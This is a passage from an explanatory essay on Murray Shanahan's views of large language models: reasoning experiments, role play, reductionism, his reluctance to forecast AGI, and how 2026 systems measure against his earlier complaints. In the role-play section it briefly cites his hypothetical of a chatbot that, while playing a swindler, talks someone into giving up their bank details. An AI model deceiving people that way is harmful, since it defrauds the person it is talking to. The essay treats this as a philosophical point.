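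Shanahan has also conceded that a model can do a lot without a body. In his retrospective on deep learning, he writes that LLMs can perform "impressive feats of abstraction" even though their common sense, "such as it is", has no direct grounding in sensing and acting. He adds that interest in deep reinforcement learning as a route to AGI has somewhat subsided since LLMs arrived. He thinks sophisticated agents built on LLMs will still have to deal with common sense, abstraction and the representation of objects and relations, but he now allows that the solutions may be implicit and learned. This is a change from his work on hybrids and PrediNet, where he had tried to design the solutions himself. It also weakens his earlier argument against forecasting, which was that general AI needed an unknown number of conceptual breakthroughs. If training can supply some of what was missing, researchers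 may not have to work it all out first.

### Early experiments on reasoning

Shanahan considered reasoning a harder case than belief, because the validity of a logical argument doesn't depend on what its words refer to. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever "squirgle" and "splonky" mean. A model's lack of contact with the world is therefore no objection to saying that it reasons, but Shanahan questioned whether anyone could trust the results.

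In *Selection-Inference* (2022), Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins tested the Gopher models from Shanahan's own laboratory, DeepMind, on 50 tasks that involved logic, with five worked examples in each prompt. The models were fairly good at single steps, but did worse when a problem needed several steps or contained irrelevant facts. On the 38 multiple-choice logic tasks, the largest model, with 280 billion parameters, averaged only 13.6% above chance. Making the models larger also helped less with logic than with other language tasks.

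To fix this, the team split each step of reasoning into two stages. In the selection stage, a language model is given the question and a list of facts, and scores the facts to choose which to use, so it cannot make any up. In the inference stage, the model is given only the chosen facts, without the question, and writes what follows from them. The program adds this conclusion to the list and repeats both stages. In one problem, the question is what colour Greg is, and the facts are that Greg is a lion, Brian is a lion and Brian is white. The system first selects the two facts about Brian and infers that lions are often white. It then combines this with the fact that Greg is a lion to conclude that Greg is white. Because the model is not given the question during the inference stage, it cannot choose an answer first and invent reasons for it afterwards.

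Creswell and colleagues compared this with asking for the answer directly and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt spell out their intermediate steps. These are the average scores on ten of the tasks:

| Model size (parameters) | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Direct answer | 2.94% |
| 7 billion | Chain of thought | 41.32% |
| 7 billion | Selection-Inference | 58.75% |
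| 280 billion | Direct answer | 31.19% |
| 280 billion | Chain of thought | 44.03% |

With the right structure around it, the small model beat one forty times its size. The jump from 2.94% is misleading because an answer had to match the expected wording exactly. When the small model could choose from a list of answers, it scored 57.31% without any help, although guessing is also more likely to succeed on such a test. The 17-point gain over chain of thought is a fairer measure. The researchers also supplied all the facts each problem needed and fixed the number of steps in advance.

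Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, removed that last restriction. They trained one component to decide when the system had enough to answer, and another to judge partial chains of reasoning so that the system could search for the best one. The system scored 88.1% on a set of logic puzzles and 78.1% on school science questions. They consider a chain valid if every statement it uses is given at the start or derived earlier, and every conclusion follows logically. The design guarantees the first condition, but the second depends on the inference model getting each step right.

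These figures describe the models of 2022 and don't show what later ones can do. Even then, Shanahan asked whether further scaling could make an LLM's reasoning indistinguishable from that of a theorem prover, a program that applies rules of logic mechanically, and answered "Maybe". But he thought that to trust a model's arguments fully, one would have to find a mechanism inside it that really followed the logic.

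### The charge of reductionism

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, cite Shanahan's paper as an explicit statement of the view they reject. The three philosophers agree that LLMs produce text one token at a time, but deny that this is all they do. They compare LLMs to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started to sell and improve it as one. Developers likewise give a word-predicting model a new function, they argue, when they train it further to answer questions and give advice. They also compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone cannot explain why the baseball model gives poor advice on whisking an egg.

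Shanahan had discussed further training in 2022 and thought it changed little. In his view, it slightly alters the question put to the model, from which words are likely to come next to which words that users and raters would approve of are likely to come next. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but it rather helps his critics. Raters approve of text because it answers the question, so it is hard to explain the model's behaviour without mentioning answers.

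Shanahan (2024) replied to the broader charge in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, a note posted in December 2024. He writes that he does not endorse reductionism and wishes he had chosen his words more carefully. He had written that many tasks "can be reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now say "cast as". Following Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, he is asking how people should use words, not what LLMs ultimately are. When he says that an LLM does not literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for an LLM, even when it would be for a person who said the same thing.

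The original paper largely supports him, since he wrote there that he was not arguing that LLM-based systems could never warrant talk of beliefs. But he also wrote that "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction", and his critics reasonably took that literally.

### Role play and the Oxford objections

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, offer a way to keep using words such as "believes" without taking them literally, by treating the chatbot as playing a character who believes things. If a model finished training before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and names France as champions, it is playing a well-informed person from 2018. The character is never quite fixed, as a game of twenty questions illustrates. A chatbot asked to think of an object need not settle on one. If the player gives up and has it generate the final answer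 twice, it may name two different objects, both consistent with everything it has said. Shanahan and his colleagues suggest that it likewise keeps a range of possible characters in play and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. They therefore admit that "role play" is an imperfect comparison if it suggests an actor who has studied one character in advance, and they liken the chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre instead.

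In October 2024 Shanahan presented this proposal in Oxford, where two commentators pressed him on it. Storrs-Fox writes in *How To Think About Large Language Models*, a write-up of the event, that the computer scientist Rahul Santhanam asked whether role play might itself require beliefs and intentions. If it does, the reasons for not ascribing beliefs to a chatbot are also reasons for not saying it plays a role. Shanahan could answer that he means only that the system produces what a given character would probably say, which requires no beliefs. But then "role play" is another human term used loosely, and he has to show that it misleads people less than "believes" does.

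Santhanam also doubted that there is a clear line between playing at something and doing it. Chess computers really play chess, he said, and perhaps even know the best move. Shanahan partly agrees. He told the Santa Fe Institute podcast that if a chatbot playing a swindler talks someone into handing over their bank details, the role play makes no difference to the victim. He still held that people are the authentic case to compare with, because it matters if he falls over and hurts himself but not if a language model says that it has.

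The philosopher Anita Avramides asked what exactly the models lack, and whether they could in principle take part in our world fully enough to believe and know things. She also warned against selling "our words cheap" by applying them to systems that are merely good enough. Shanahan's note of that December offers a partial answer. He writes that the word "belief" has its original home in a scene where someone asks whether a pot is full of water, and another person goes over, looks inside and reports back. A simple chatbot can't do that. He thinks the need for caution in using such words gradually lessens as engineers add vision, tools and a body, but he names no point at which it disappears. A robot with a camera could inspect the pot, but he had been wary of SayCan partly because it had not learned language by talking to others in a shared world. He doesn't make clear whether a machine that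 can go and look would also need to learn language that way.

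## How close he has said general AI is since ChatGPT

Shanahan has given no known date or probability for general AI since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. When an interviewer asked him directly in October 2024, he called making predictions "a fool's game". Most of his interviews in these years were about other questions, mainly whether language models can believe, reason or be conscious. Readers can easily mistake his answers to those questions for a view on how close general AI is.

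### What he told interviewers

Machine Learning Street Talk's *Consciousness, Embodiment, Language Models* came out on 24 December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT. Its chapters cover consciousness, embodiment, symbol grounding, emergence, reasoning and prompt engineering. None is about AGI or its timing, though Shanahan may have touched on either in passing. According to the programme's description, he called LLMs formidable and versatile but doubted that connecting one to a body would make it use language as people do. This doubt is about one way of making the models more human-like, so it doesn't show how close he thought general AI was.

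He appeared a month later on the podcast Many Minds (2023). The host, Kensy Cooperrider, said Shanahan argues that people should not describe LLMs in human terms, and added, "Not yet, anyway." The two also discussed what it might take for the models to eventually gain richer, more human-like capacities. "Yet" and "eventually" are Cooperrider's words and don't indicate how long that might take, but they fit Shanahan's paper, which had allowed that later systems might have beliefs.

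In July 2024 he returned to Machine Learning Street Talk for an episode of more than two hours, *Machines Don't Think Like Us*. Its chapters include agency, embodiment, reasoning, the Turing test and ARC, a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed to test whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar rule. Again, no chapter is about when AGI will arrive. A machine could think quite differently from people and still match them, and Shanahan's own book had defined human-level AI to allow for this, so the title need not mean that machines have a long way to go.

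His clearest statement comes from *What kind of intelligence is an LLM?*, an October 2024 episode of the Santa Fe Institute's podcast. When Melanie Mitchell, one of the hosts, brought up his book on the singularity, he replied, "Yeah, that was a mistake." She told him that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected machines to be smarter than humans across the board in less than a decade, and that some people at DeepMind had predicted AGI within a decade, and asked what he thought. Shanahan joked that he was hoping somebody would appear at the door so that he wouldn't have to answer. He then said that nobody had predicted how things would unfold, especially with language models. After 18 months of "progress, seeming progress", it was not clear to him whether it would continue. He did expect existing technology to have a dramatic impact, which would take a while to unfold.

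His remark about the book is too short and lighthearted to count as a retraction. He did not say what the mistake was, and he may have meant only that the book invited ten years of awkward questions.

His reason for not predicting had changed. In 2017 he had argued that general AI needed an unknown number of conceptual breakthroughs. Now he pointed to the poor record of forecasts. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year, but a weaker reason to give no odds at all, since someone who is very unsure can still offer a wide range. The surprise he has described most fully is that GPT-3 could learn from its prompt, which was more than he had expected. If forecasts usually err that way, forecasters should move their dates earlier. Shanahan did not draw this conclusion, and his phrase "seeming progress" suggests he was unsure how much of the advance was real.

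Shanahan had some cause for doubt. He said that LLMs could summarise an enormous text instantly and the next moment give an answer that no toddler would. Tomer Ullman, the Harvard psychologist on the same episode, was more sceptical. He disagreed both with people who say that children and LLMs climb the same mountain by different paths and with those who say that they climb different mountains of much the same height.

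Ullman's main example was the Sally–Anne test. Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a cupboard. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief says she will look in the basket when she comes back. Ullman said that an early model passed the test but failed when people changed the girls' names. Later models coped with such changes and seemed to perform like children of six or nine, yet they still failed on variations that would not trouble an adult. He suspected that developers were in effect adding entries to a lookup table each time somebody found a failure. If so, a model could keep improving at tests for years without becoming general. Ullman admitted that this view was getting "harder and harder" to maintain, and he gave no date for AGI either. The two guests differed in how much they thought existing models had learned.

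Shanahan's next long interview was with his employer, Google DeepMind. In *Consciousness, Reasoning and the Philosophy of AI with Murray Shanahan* (April 2025), he and the presenter Hannah Fry spent about five minutes on reasoning, seven on the Turing test and possible alternatives, and a minute and a half on embodied AI. The description mentions the future of AI, so Fry may have asked him where AI was heading, but no chapter is devoted to AGI. No forecast by Shanahan from late 2025 or 2026 is known.

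### Why deep reinforcement learning lost favour

Shanahan has said that interest in deep reinforcement learning as a route to AGI has subsided, which bears indirectly on how close AGI is. He means the route he had in mind when he proposed the animal tests, in which an agent starts out knowing nothing, acts in a simulated world for rewards, and learns the ideas of object, path and container much as an animal does. Language comes later and builds on those ideas. LLM developers started with language and then added images, tools and sometimes a robot. Their models could attempt almost any task that someone could put into words, so it is easy to see why researchers switched.

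This is an observation about what researchers find promising. Nobody had shown that the older route could not work. The hope that a system could learn everything from scratch through reinforcement learning lost favour, but developers still use the method to tune chatbots, with human approval as the reward.

Shanahan says that agents built around LLMs must still solve common sense and abstraction. This doesn't necessarily mean that AGI is far off, because he is only saying what such an agent must contain, and training might already have supplied some of it. It is hard to see what would count against this claim. If an agent copes with every new container it meets, Shanahan can say that it has learned an implicit solution, and if it fails, he can say that it lacks one. He does suggest addressing this by reverse-engineering the agents to find out how they do it. Researchers might then find separate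 representations of objects and relations inside a capable model, as his earlier work suggests, or something quite different.

### Colleagues who give dates

Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, is far more willing to forecast. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), a December interview with Fry, he defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He said it might be one year away or five, and guessed about two. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports those odds and says he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI would be able to do everything human minds can, including inventing new theories in physics.

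Legg also explained how he would test for minimal AGI. The AI would first have to manage every task in a large set for which testers knew how people typically perform. A team would then get a month or two to find any ordinary mental task at which it failed, and could look inside the system to do so. Legg would say that minimal AGI had, for practical purposes, arrived only if the team found no such task.

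Legg described existing systems much as Shanahan had a year earlier. They could use some 150 languages but were poor at learning new skills over a long period. They could recognise two cars in a picture and still get wrong which was bigger, because they did not allow for one being further away. But Legg saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing these problems. Some needed more data of the right kind. Continual learning might need a separate memory for new information, which engineers would gradually train back into the model. He could estimate how long the work would take because he thought he knew roughly what it involved. Shanahan had said in 2014 that nobody really knew what the missing pieces were, and in 2024 he could not say whether progress would even continue.

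The two men's targets also differ. Legg's minimal AGI only has to do cognitive tasks, whereas Shanahan has long suspected that general intelligence depends on dealing with a physical or simulated world. Legg said he often finds that people who disagree about timelines are using different definitions.

Other forecasts from DeepMind are similar to Legg's. Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, reports on a safety paper, released in the same month as Shanahan's interview with Fry, that called human-level AI by 2030 plausible. Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, also thinks AGI could be ready by 2030, according to Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis included reasoning, hierarchical planning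 and long-term memory in what models lacked.

In September 2026 researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about a world with AGI. Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika signed the opening essay, whose summary begins "As we near AGI" and gives no year. The institute's disclaimer says its essays are their authors' ideas, not Google's official view, so Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, goes a little too far in presenting this as the company saying that AGI is close. Shanahan wrote none of the first five essays. Working for the same company is no evidence that he shares these estimates, and Mitchell remarked on how openly he had talked about his uncertainty despite his job there.

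### His old list and the results of 2026

The complaints Shanahan made about AI between 2016 and 2022 were specific enough to check against what machines could do in 2026. The comparison below is not his, and he might weigh the results differently.

One complaint, dating back to DQN, was that AI learned new tasks slowly and was poor at trying out new actions. The closest recent test is ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles he had discussed on Machine Learning Street Talk. It puts an agent in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, so it must explore, work out the goal and how the environment behaves, and then plan. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96%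 of the levels.

The old complaint therefore no longer holds as a general statement about AI. The gap between the two scores also supports Shanahan's distinction between a model and the system around it, since the same model did far better when the software let it keep its train of thought. But Astra, unlike DQN, which started from nothing, had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Its score shows that it can apply past learning in a new setting, which is what Shanahan meant by transfer, but not that it can learn from little experience overall. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed that month for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to learn from the whole internet. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, warns against treating even a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

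Shanahan cared about physical skill because he thought general abilities grew out of it. The scores that the AGI Society highlights for Astra come from puzzles, exams and work on a computer, so none measures how well it could control a body. But if a machine had to learn to move about before it could apply its knowledge in new situations, Astra, which is built on a language model, should have struggled with ARC-AGI-3, and it did not. This weakens the claim that a machine must learn to control a body first, although ARC-AGI-3's abstract environments may require less physical understanding than a kitchen does.

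Shanahan had also complained in 2018 that AI was not good at innovation. The strongest evidence against this comes from mathematics. Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems. That September, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. It is hard to call a system that can produce such a proof incapable of innovation. But mathematics suits machines unusually well because a program can check a finished proof, and there is no comparable way to check a new scientific concept or a good question.

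Ben Goertzel, another AGI researcher, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. A different system produced the Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof does not refute his judgment of Astra. The AGI Society points out that AGI means one system that can do it all, and that no single system may be able to do everything several can do between them. Still, Astra did well both in unfamiliar environments and on hard mathematics, so at least those two abilities exist in one system.

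Common sense is the item on Shanahan's list that these results settle least. He had wanted to test it with food hidden under cups or in closed boxes. Mitchell still thinks that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition, and in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* she proposes adapting the methods psychologists use on babies and animals. Shanahan and his colleagues had made a similar proposal in 2020. She also cites, as a warning, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Astra would probably do well on the cups and boxes, given its success in unfamiliar environments. But the ARC environments are abstract puzzles with their own rules, and an agent could master all of them without knowing that food stays in a closed box.
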